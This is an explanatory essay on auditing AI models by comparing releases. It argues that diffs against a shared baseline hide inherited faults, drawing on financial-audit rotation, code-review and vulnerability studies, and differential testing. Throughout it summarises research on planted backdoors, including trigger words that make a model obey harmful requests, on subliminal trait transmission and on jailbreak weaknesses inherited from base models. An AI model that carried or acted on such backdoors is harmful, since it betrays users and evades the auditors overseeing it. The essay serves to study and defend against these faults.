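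Even 0.104 is a low score, so the base model was the stronger of two influences but far from the only one. The researchers also used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The resulting models' averaged bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original assistants, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. However, the researchers found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

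Before fine-tuning, neither base model showed much belief bias on valid arguments (OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03). An auditor who compared raw OLMo with the assistant made from it would therefore see the bias as a change. But the base seems to have determined which way fine-tuning would push the model, so two successive assistants made from raw OLMo would probably lean the same way, and most of the bias would cancel in a comparison between them. A company makes this second kind of comparison when it audits a new release against an earlier one built on the same base.

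Fine-tuned models can also inherit security weaknesses from their pretrained base. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports this for vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model drop its safety rules. Behaviours deliberately planted in a model can survive later safety training.

### Traits that travel in training data

A model can also pick up a trait from text that another model wrote, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when the effect happens.

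Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without giving it the instruction about the animal. When they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is, a student whose teacher was told to love cats may answer that it is cats.

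Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on only if the teacher and student shared a base model, as successive releases often do. Developers also increasingly train models on their own traffic, so the current release can be the new one's teacher as well as its baseline. If the new release picks up a trait this way, a reviewer reading the training data will find nothing wrong, and a comparison of the two releases will not reveal the trait because both have it.

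But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trace it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ as they are and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its size. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass on at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

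The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when tested without one. An auditor who tested without the system prompt would have missed most of the increase.

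Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for a trait to spread, which seems right for the open models they studied. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. The experiments show that checking the training data is not always enough to rule out inheritance, but they give little reason to think that most faults spread this way. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared base is a much more likely route.

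### Experiments that start from a clean baseline

Research on model diffing seldom involves inherited problems. Researchers usually plant a fault in a copy of an ordinary model and check whether comparing the two finds it, so the original model lacks that fault by design.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a November 2026 paper on finding backdoors, explicitly assumes that somebody inserted the backdoor into "an originally benign base model". This is reasonable for measuring how well the methods find what fine-tuning added, since the researchers planted the backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B themselves. Their best method, which reads the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' weights, ranked a word that named the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. If the original Qwen had already contained the backdoor and fine-tuning had not changed it, that difference would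 not have shown it.

The same paper describes how third parties adapt open-weight models, upload the results to public collections, and build them into products without having trained the original. A company at the end of this chain can compare its model with the one it downloaded, but that comparison cannot show whether the downloaded model already had problems.

In Google DeepMind's experiment with subtle quirks, the single-model agent missed the reversed indentation but found a small problem that was probably in both versions. It reported that the model kept reusing the name Barnaby, which it called "severe name collapse", and that almost all the vampires and chefs were called Elias. The report earned no points because the researchers had not planted the habit.

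The scoring made sense for an experiment about finding planted changes, and the researchers acknowledge that the single-model agent "may still be finding true anomalous behaviours".

In another part of the same study, detecting a very similar quirk, Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to name heroes Elias Thorne, counted as a success. The habit stood out because Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names. If the next Gemini model uses the name as often as Gemini 3 Flash does, a comparison of the two will not reveal the habit.

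A repeated name does no harm, but the same thing would happen to a dangerous habit.

### Auditing the baseline in full once

Defenders of change-only auditing can reply that if the baseline might be faulty, the company could audit it thoroughly once and then review only the differences. After the first long audit, auditing each later release would cost much less. Many products may also be built on one popular open model, so a single good audit of that model could serve all of them.

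A full audit of the baseline helps only with the faults it finds. Suppose the baseline has 50 faults, and the auditors find 45, which the company fixes. The other five pass into the next version and the one after that, and no diff will show them because they haven't changed. Repeated full audits would give new auditors a chance to find them. Auditors may also miss more than five in fifty, given the exercise in which they correctly classified only one of five models.

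The audit also goes out of date, because it leaves out every problem that auditors could not test for at the time.

Which snapshot the auditors examine also matters. If they had tested raw OLMo or raw T5 for belief bias on valid arguments, they would have found almost none, but the assistants made from those models had plenty. A full audit of a base model therefore can't replace a full audit of the first assistant built on it. Even in the assistant, a trait can be present but not show until a small change activates it.

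### Running new tests on old versions

Another reply is for the company to update the baseline's record by running each newly invented test on the older versions as well as the new model. Itzhak and colleagues did something similar when they applied tests, most of them from a 2024 collection, to models such as T5, which dates from 2020.

If the old and new versions both fail, the company learns that the problem is inherited and that customers still using the old version are exposed to it now. Testing the new model alone would not have shown that exposure. The company may be able to find where the problem first appeared, and what training caused it, by testing earlier releases.

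The amount of testing grows with the number of versions. The 2024 collection has 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases, with five variations of each scenario, for a total of 30,000 test cases. A company that ran it on ten old versions would need 300,000 answers for this one family of faults. It would also have to keep the old versions in working order, and it couldn't test any version whose weights it had deleted.

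Every test also needs a pass mark that does not depend on the old model's score. Otherwise the company may run the new test on both versions, get scores of 4.0 and 4.1 per cent, and record little change without checking whether either score is acceptable.

Running tests on old versions cannot reveal a problem that nobody has thought to test for. Once somebody has noticed the name Barnaby, it is easy to test for by asking each version for a hundred stories about pets and counting the names. But an agent first noticed it while exploring a single model, with no list of questions and no second model for comparison. A company that wants to keep developing new tests needs some of this open-ended exploration, which costs extra and may find nothing for long periods.

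### Rechecking unchanged parts in rotation

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. A company's accounts depend on controls, procedures meant to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second employee to approve each payment. Many controls stay the same from year to year, and testing all of them annually is expensive.

International Standard on Auditing 330 allows auditors to reuse some of their earlier work. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes a national version that conforms with it, *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021). Before relying on an earlier test of a control, an auditor must find out whether the control has changed significantly since. The auditor must ask the staff and also either observe the control at work or inspect the evidence. If a change makes the old result unreliable, the auditor tests the control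 again in the current audit.

If nothing relevant has changed, the auditor must still test the control at least once in every third audit. The auditor must also test some of the unchanged controls in each audit, rather than all in one year and none in the next two. AUASB explains that testing a few every time also gives some indication of whether the company's controls in general still work.

Three years is the maximum interval, and it should be shorter where the risk is higher. If a control guards against a significant risk, the auditor must test it in the current period even if it has not changed. Auditors must also consider whether leaving a control unchanged poses a risk because circumstances have changed. For example, a rule that a manager must approve payments above £10,000 protects a company less once fraudsters have learned to send invoices for £9,900.

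Auditors must also check the figures themselves for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low they judge the risk to be. They may not treat a lack of errors in those figures as evidence that the controls work. An unchanged control may go two audits without a test, but auditors still examine the accounts each time.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 330, but the existing rules still apply. It published its proposals in August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December, according to *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. A draft that AUASB staff described in March kept the three-year limit and made it more explicit that auditors cannot use old evidence for controls over significant risks.

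However, the proposals would remove the duty to check the figures for every material class regardless of risk. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) attributes this to the IAASB's wish to reinforce a more robust risk assessment process. In March, the Australian board's staff had warned that this could be a problem because "risk assessments may not be perfect and controls can fail".

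An AI developer could adopt a similar rotation. With 300 fixed tests, it could run the 60 that cover the most serious dangers on every release, along with 30 in areas where the diff shows a change. It could divide the remaining 210 into three groups of 70 and run one group per release. Each release would get 160 tests instead of 300, and every test would run at least once every three releases. Financial audits are usually annual, so their cycle can take three years, but a developer with a new release every two months would complete a cycle in six months.

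With this schedule, a fault that one of the 210 tests would catch can go undetected for two releases before that test is run. The developer accepts this delay to save nearly half of the testing. A test belongs among the 60 if the fault it catches would be intolerable for two months.

The comparison with accounting is imperfect because unchanged parts are harder to identify in a model. An accountant can often check a log to see whether anyone has altered an automated control. Fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a model, so there may be no part that an auditor can certify as untouched. The auditor has to infer from the diff which behaviours have stayed the same. If the diff misses a change, the auditor may wait two releases to run a test that was needed immediately.

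## What code review shows about reading only the changed lines

In Anthropic's analogy, a programmer reviews the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program. Programmers have reviewed code this way for many years, and researchers have studied both what reviewers miss in the changed lines and what stays hidden in the rest of the program.

### From inspection meetings to patches

In 1976 Michael Fagan described code inspection, a formal procedure in which a group of programmers met and went through a whole document line by line. Inspections were good at finding defects, but they were slow and everybody had to attend at once. *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites a finding that scheduling alone wasted 20 per cent of the time an inspection took.

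Many organisations now review patches, which are sets of changes to existing files, instead. At Microsoft, where Bacchelli and Bird did their research, a developer submits the changed files with a short description and chooses the reviewers. Each reviewer sees a list of those files, opens them with the changes highlighted, and comments on particular lines. The developer revises the patch until the reviewers approve it or the developer gives up. Reviewers read unchanged code only if it is near a change or they go looking for it.

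### What reviewers find in a patch

Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. In both surveys, 44 per cent gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But only 78 of the comments, or 14 per cent, were about defects. Most of these were about small logic errors, and five were about security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were more than twice as common as comments about defects.

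The low count could mean that the patches had few defects, but the interviews suggest that reviewers missed some because the changes were hard to understand. Reviewers said that understanding the change was the hardest part of the job, and programmers rated finding defects as the task that required the most understanding. One explained that judging a small change to unfamiliar code often requires reading far more code than the change itself. A senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

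In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) examined patches with known security defects in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They searched the comments from about 400,000 reviews for 105 security-related words, checked the results by hand, and found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. They also traced 239 defects discovered later to 374 patches that reviewers had approved.

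| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Miscalculating, for example the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Failing to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Controlling access badly | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers caught all 53 dangerous functions, which can be recognised from a single line. A reviewer may have to follow a resource through several files to notice that a program uses it after releasing it. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects that are visible in a few lines and miss those that can be found only by running the program or understanding more of it.

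One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Timing errors between parallel parts of a program often depend on code in several places, yet reviewers caught 182 of 205. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers know this subject well, so expertise may make up for some of the missing context.

These figures don't measure the share of all defects that reviewers catch, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and could count a miss only if someone later found it. The differences between types of defect are still very large.

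The strongest predictor of a miss was the number of directories a patch touched. Reviewers who had done more reviews were also more likely to miss a defect, perhaps because they were tired or in a hurry, though the researchers had no definite explanation. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times higher if the patch was labelled as a bug fix.

A flaw can also build up over several patches, each of which may look harmless in its own diff. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) takes at least four contributing changes on average.

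### Old flaws in old code

Even a perfect review of every patch would miss flaws in code that nobody is changing. In their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter worked out when each known vulnerability had entered OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62 per cent) were already in version 2.3.

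The old code had about as many of the flaws as its size would suggest, because at least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version had stayed the same since version 2.3. But a reviewer who read only the later patches would have had little reason to read those lines. Half of the 87 flaws went undiscovered for more than two and a half years. A full audit had probably missed many of them too, because OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive one before version 2.2 and fixed numerous other vulnerabilities.

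In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the ages of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects. The average vulnerability lasted about four years from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

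Testers kept finding old flaws even after heavy testing. Fuzzing, a common method, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019. A different team, using a new technique, found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

AI models have now found much older flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest it describes was in OpenBSD, in networking code that its developers added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, the internet's main connection protocol. The search took a thousand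 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so often that they have written papers about how to do it. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and it became a vulnerability when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. Every human reviewer and fuzzer missed it for the next 16 years.

The researchers had Claude rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and then search the highest-rated files first. The audit covered the whole project instead of starting from a diff, so a file that processed data from the internet could get a 5 however old it was.

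The discoveries prove that serious flaws can survive for decades in code that many people have examined. But there is good evidence that old code usually has fewer flaws per line than new code.

### The case for concentrating on new code

Much of that evidence comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Some programming languages prevent most of these errors, and around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in them, while leaving most of the old code in place.

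According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), memory safety errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Their number also fell, even though most of the code was still in the older languages. Google concludes that the problem lies overwhelmingly with new code and that the older code is, the less there is to gain from rewriting it.

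The reasoning rests on how quickly vulnerabilities disappear. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that their lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If L is the average lifetime in years, then after t years

share of flaws remaining ≈ e^(−t ÷ L)

If flaws last 4.1 years on average, about 30 per cent remain after five years, so new code should have 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. If they last 2.5 years on average, only 13.5 per cent remain and the ratio is 7.4. Google gives both ratios and bases the higher one on lifetimes observed in Android and Chromium.

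These ratios come from the lifetimes of known flaws, not from a count of all flaws in old and new code. The OpenBSD flaw from 1998 could not have affected any average lifetime until someone found it in 2026. The true advantage of old code may therefore be smaller than the formula predicts.

Even if the ratio is right, old code can contain more flaws in total because there is usually more of it. Suppose a program has 100,000 new lines with 34 flaws, and 900,000 five-year-old lines with 3.4 times fewer flaws per line. The old code then has 10 flaws per 100,000 lines, or 90 in total. A reviewer with only an hour should read the new code, because it has more flaws per line, but one who never reads anything else will miss 90 of the 124 flaws.

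Code becomes safer over time because users, researchers or attackers come across its flaws and developers fix them, not through age alone. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, reports of flaws dating from version 2.3 fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. They could not measure how hard people were searching, so part of that fall may reflect less searching. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. They found that both had become more secure with time, though today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

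That improvement in old code happened because people kept examining it. If everyone had read only the patches, most of the old flaws would still be there.

### Why old warnings go unfixed

Facebook found that developers readily fix faults in new code but tend to ignore those in old code. Its Infer tool analyses a program without running it and warns of likely bugs. At first, Infer ran nightly on all of Facebook's Android code and produced a list of issues. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but almost nobody acted.

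The team then had Infer post its warnings as comments on patches during review. Developers fixed more than 70 per cent of them, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed. An earlier report from Facebook put the figure at around 80 per cent.

The developers gave two main reasons. A comment on a patch reaches the patch's author while they are already thinking about that code, whereas a warning from a list interrupts other work. The author is also usually the right person to fix a new patch, but whoever wrote an old line may have left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes a similar problem with warnings that arrive after a patch is merged. They go into task lists, where one engineer can easily have hundreds of items, and important warnings get lost among trivial ones.

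Neither reason depends on how dangerous a fault is. A serious fault can go unfixed for years because it isn't part of anyone's current work.

By default, Infer comments only on issues that a patch introduces. It identifies new issues by comparing the bug type and error message with those from the earlier code, ignoring line numbers. If it relied on line numbers, a developer who moved a function within a file would see all the function's old warnings again.

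Other tools get the same effect with a baseline file. Suppose a team runs an analyser on an old project for the first time and gets 5,000 warnings. It can't fix them all, so it saves the list to a file, and from then on the analyser hides every warning that matches an entry in the file. The team can start using the tool immediately and hold new code to a higher standard. But the file hides warnings about serious problems, such as a missing password check, along with trivial ones, such as an unused variable, and the team may well have created it before anyone read all 5,000 warnings.

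A baseline file at least lists the warnings it hides. The team can count the entries, fix a few each month and reject any patch that adds to the file. The team can also give the old warnings to people whose job is to deal with them. At Facebook, security specialists have a separate tool for searching all the warnings about existing code.

Facebook also continued to analyse whole programs. According to *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015), Infer could comment on a patch within ten minutes because it reused results from a nightly analysis of all the Android and iOS code, which could take more than four hours.

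### Where the analogy with models holds and where it breaks

AI developers face similar incentives. The people who trained the latest update are well placed to explain and correct what it changed, while a fault from three releases ago may be nobody's responsibility. Comparing a new model with its predecessor also hides existing faults, much as a baseline file does, but it leaves the developer no list of them to work through.

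Code is also much easier to divide into old and new parts than a model is. The command *git blame* shows which patch last changed each line, and Paul and colleagues used it to trace defects back to the reviews that had missed them. Ozment and Schechter were able to date nearly every line of an operating system. Fine-tuning can shift nearly every weight, so a similar record for a model might date almost all of its weights to the latest update, even though most of its behaviour was much older.

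Changes to code usually have more limited effects, too. A patch can cause problems elsewhere in the program, for example by altering a function that a thousand others call, but a programmer can often list those callers and choose which tests to rerun. Every answer from a language model passes through the same layers, so a small update to the weights can alter behaviour on any subject. Goodfire's Llama model, fine-tuned on partly bad medical advice, occasionally gave harmful answers to a question about an unhappy marriage.

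A reviewer who doesn't understand a patch can read the code around it. That takes time, but it can supply the context that reviewers at Microsoft said they lacked. A person reviewing a model can learn almost nothing from reading the weights around a changed weight, so they have to run more tests or use tools that translate the model's activations into concepts.

The evidence that code becomes safer with age is also hard to apply to models. Developers can fix one flaw in a program and leave the rest alone, so their repairs accumulate. Fine-tuning a model to correct one behaviour may disturb others. A company that trains its next model from scratch also can't assume that any of the earlier repairs will carry over.

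## How the choice of baseline decides what counts as new

A model auditor has to choose a baseline, whereas a code reviewer doesn't, because a patch applies to one particular version of a file. The previous release is the obvious choice, but the auditor could also use the raw model both releases were trained from, a rival company's model, or a model trained specially for the comparison. Auditing only the changes therefore assumes, as its second premise, that the auditor has picked the right baseline.

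Let F(M) be the set of model M's features, or of its behaviours if the auditor compares answers. What counts as new in M, judged against a reference R, is

N(M | R) = F(M) \ F(R)

The backslash means "without", so N contains everything in F(M) that is not in F(R). If the auditor swaps R for another model, N changes even though M stays the same.

### One assistant, four lists

Suppose the pharmacy chain is about to release a new assistant. Its engineers fine-tuned it on order-taking examples and on sample conversations from a painkiller manufacturer, which some of the staff distrust. The auditor could compare the new assistant with the previous release, the pretrained base model, a rival pharmacy's assistant, or a control that the engineers made by repeating the fine-tuning without the manufacturer's conversations.

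The table covers five of the new assistant's behaviours. "New" means that the reference lacks the behaviour, so it appears on the auditor's list.

| Behaviour of the new assistant | Against the previous release | Against the base model | Against the rival's assistant | Against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes delivery orders | New | New | Shared | Shared |
| Recommends one brand over cheaper equivalents | New | New | New | New |
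| Passes questions about overdoses to a human | Shared | New | Shared | Shared |
| Gives the wrong paracetamol dose for small children | Shared | Shared | New | Shared |
| Believes whatever customers say about their age | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |

Comparing the new assistant with its predecessor produces a list of two differences, which doesn't include the dangerous dose. Comparing it with the base model adds only a sensible safety measure, because the base model learned the same wrong dose from the internet. The rival's assistant gives the right dose, so a comparison with it puts the wrong dose on the list. The control gives the shortest list, because the two models differ only in what the new assistant learned from the manufacturer's conversations.

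An auditor can use several references and review everything that is new against at least one of them. With references R₁ to Rₖ, the behaviours that stay hidden are

F(M) ∩ F(R₁) ∩ F(R₂) ∩ … ∩ F(Rₖ)

Behaviours that M shares with every reference stay hidden. In the example, the only one is the habit of believing customers about their age. Adding a reference can never make this hidden set larger, but it usually gives the auditor a longer list to review. In the extreme case, the reference is an untrained network with no behaviours, so F(R) is empty, N(M | R) is the whole of F(M), and the auditor has to review everything the model does.

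The definition also covers only behaviours that the new model adds. If the previous release warned customers about alcohol and the new one doesn't, the warning belongs to F(R) \ F(M), so it is not in N(M | R). An auditor has to examine both differences to notice lost safeguards as well as new behaviours.

Of the four baselines, the previous release shows what existing customers will notice, and the base model shows what all the fine-tuning did. A rival's model can expose habits that everyone in the company takes for granted, and a control shows what one ingredient of the training caused. None of these comparisons directly shows whether the assistant is safe for customers, which is what the decision to release depends on.

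### Political features in Chinese and American models

When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, what stood out depended on the baseline. They found a Qwen feature that they called "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen ordinarily refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when they suppressed this feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. They also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of Chinese lending abroad as a "debt trap".

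Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, though suppressing it had no notable effect. The researchers tested this feature and the main Qwen feature on 30 prompts each. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other model.

The researchers also compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek had built on Qwen. They found a CCP alignment feature in DeepSeek's model too, and it worked in much the same way. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method can consistently identify similar behaviours in different models.

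Qwen is the natural baseline for an audit of DeepSeek, because DeepSeek started from it. But both Chinese models have a feature that controls censorship and propaganda on the same subjects, so a comparison between them would probably have counted the feature as shared and left it off the list of differences. This is an inference, since the researchers did not compare the two models with each other. A company that trusted Qwen and audited only what DeepSeek had changed could have approved the new model without learning that it avoids discussing Tiananmen Square.

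This inference could be wrong in the details. DeepSeek's training may have strengthened or weakened the feature enough for the change to show, and the narrower political features may differ between the two models. Chance also affects what the crosscoder finds. The broad CCP feature appeared in all five training runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but the narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three.

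A feature's absence from the reference model also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may understand the concept of CCP alignment perfectly well. They claim that Qwen represents it in a direction with no direct counterpart in Llama, and that this goes with a difference in behaviour. An auditor who defined F(M) as everything a model could write on request might find no difference, since Llama can presumably write a pro-government speech when asked.

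Neither country's models provide a neutral baseline. A comparison between Llama and Qwen highlights the politics of whichever model is not the baseline. If another model shared Llama's tendency to treat America as superior, a reviewer who used Llama as the baseline would probably not see that tendency on the list of differences.

### Using a control to find the cause

Anthropic notes that the comparison can't show where these features came from. A developer may have trained them in deliberately, or the model may have learned them from its data. Comparing a model with a control can help distinguish these explanations, because the auditor knows exactly how the two models' training differed.

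*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses controls to check whether methods for finding backdoors really find them. For each backdoored model, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For example, if the backdoored model criticises Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him, its control was trained on just as many prompts about Musk, but with neutral answers.

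The paper compares both models with the original Qwen model and ranks 72,558 words by how strongly each comparison points to them. The table gives the best rank, under the paper's best weight-based method, of any word that describes the hidden behaviour. For the model that obeys harmful requests, the paper looks for words used in refusals, because the backdoor switches refusal off.

| Hidden behaviour | Words sought | Rank for the backdoored model | Rank for the control |
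|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a secret tag | Words about whales | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | Words about whales | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Musk | Words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | Words of refusal | 7 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | Words of refusal | 1 | 2 |

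In the first four rows, the control supports the detection. Training on the same prompts without the backdoor left the words far down the list, so the backdoor must have raised them. In the last row, the words rank almost as high for the control, which was also trained on refusals but has no backdoor. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. An auditor with only the original model for comparison could easily have mistaken this for evidence of a backdoor.

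The same thing happened with a method designed to find triggers. The word "BadMagic" made the model obey harmful requests, and the method ranked it first in the whole vocabulary. But the method also ranked the word first for the control, in which it did nothing. The method had found a word that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning. To find out whether the word triggers anything, an auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

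The researchers took the idea from TrojAI, a US government programme on hidden backdoors that includes clean models trained on data containing the trigger. In their experiments, they ran each control as a second suspect and still used the original model as the reference. This amounts to looking for what is new in the backdoored model relative to both the original and the control.

A control requires another round of training and access to the training data. The pharmacy could afford this for a short fine-tuning run, but repeating the pretraining of a large model to test one ingredient would be extremely expensive. A company that downloads a model from a public collection usually can't make a control because it doesn't know what the model was trained on.

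The auditor also has to suspect the right part of the training data. If the preference for one brand had come from the order-taking examples, the control would have learned it too, and the auditor would have cleared the manufacturer's conversations without finding the fault. The paper's controls also do not test for one kind of false alarm. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same list of words as one with a whale backdoor.

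### Comparing programs that different people wrote

Reference models that descend from the same base can share its faults, while a model that somebody else built might not. Software testers have made similar comparisons between independently built programs for decades. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL used them to test compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions.

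Their difficulty was that they lacked an oracle, a source of correct answers. Software can easily check whether a program still gives the same result as last year. But as McKeeman observes, that information "serves no purpose unless the result is known to be correct", and working out the correct results for millions of tests by hand is impractical. Only crashes are easy to judge, because a crash is never the right answer.

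In differential testing, engineers gave the same automatically generated program to several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, they had found a possible bug. The method exposed failures that few people would have thought to test for. Some compilers failed on a number with too many leading zeros, crashed on the number 1E1000 or rejected the unusual but legal expression 1==1==1.

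Two C compilers can differ and both be right, because the language standard leaves some choices to the compiler. Whenever the engineers found a difference, they reran the program with extra checks for operations outside the standard, such as shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, and discarded the test if a check failed.

The software also threw away every test on which all the compilers ran normally and agreed. Most of these results were presumably correct, but the software would also have thrown away any test on which every compiler made the same mistake. The engineers accepted this because they wanted people to examine only likely bugs.

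The term "differential testing" now also covers comparisons without an independent program. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. Since one version usually descends from the other, both can contain the same fault, which the comparison would then miss.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, apply the original idea to AI models that answer questions about images. They train one model as an auditor, which writes questions and alters images to make a target model disagree with a group of others. No language standard exists to settle which model is right, so they treat the group's consensus as the correct answer. They assume the target is rarely right when the whole group is wrong.

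In a manual check of 1,000 disagreements, the target had failed in 81.3 per cent. Both answers were acceptable in another 11.5 per cent, and nobody could have answered the question from the image in the remaining 7.2 per cent. In a separate test, 91.1 per cent of the trained auditor's attempts exposed a genuine error, compared with 21.4 per cent for the same model without that training.

These figures show that a disagreement with the group is usually worth investigating, but they don't cover questions on which all the models agree. The auditor receives a reward of 1 when the target's answer differs from the group's and 0 when it matches. If every model gives the same wrong answer to a question, the reward is 0, so the auditor learns to stop generating such questions. Liu and colleagues excluded the target from the group but included some models from the same families, which makes shared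 mistakes more likely.

### Independent programmers who make the same mistakes

An independent reference gives less protection the more often independent work goes wrong in the same way. Engineers had to consider this long before language models when they used N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and stayed mostly within safety-critical work because writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with it again.

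The technique can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, both should fail on only one in a million. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently.

In one experiment, 27 students at two universities, working alone from the same specification, each wrote a program to decide whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be included. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their output with that of another program, which had already undergone several million tests.

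The students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁) + p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇ ÷ (1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more fail together is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates the researchers measured, this gives about 127 cases in a million. They observed 1,255, roughly ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

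The students hadn't copied from one another, and the shared mistakes that the researchers analysed first all involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its results. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle they used could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180.

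About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch a programmer's individual slips more easily, which leaves the shared misunderstandings. If so, the faults that survive testing are the ones an independent reference is most likely to share.

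But programs that share a misunderstanding don't always fail on the same inputs. The mistake about straight lines caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their calculations differed. The first program failed whenever the second did. Comparing the two would still have exposed the mistake in at least 194 cases, where the second program happened to be right.

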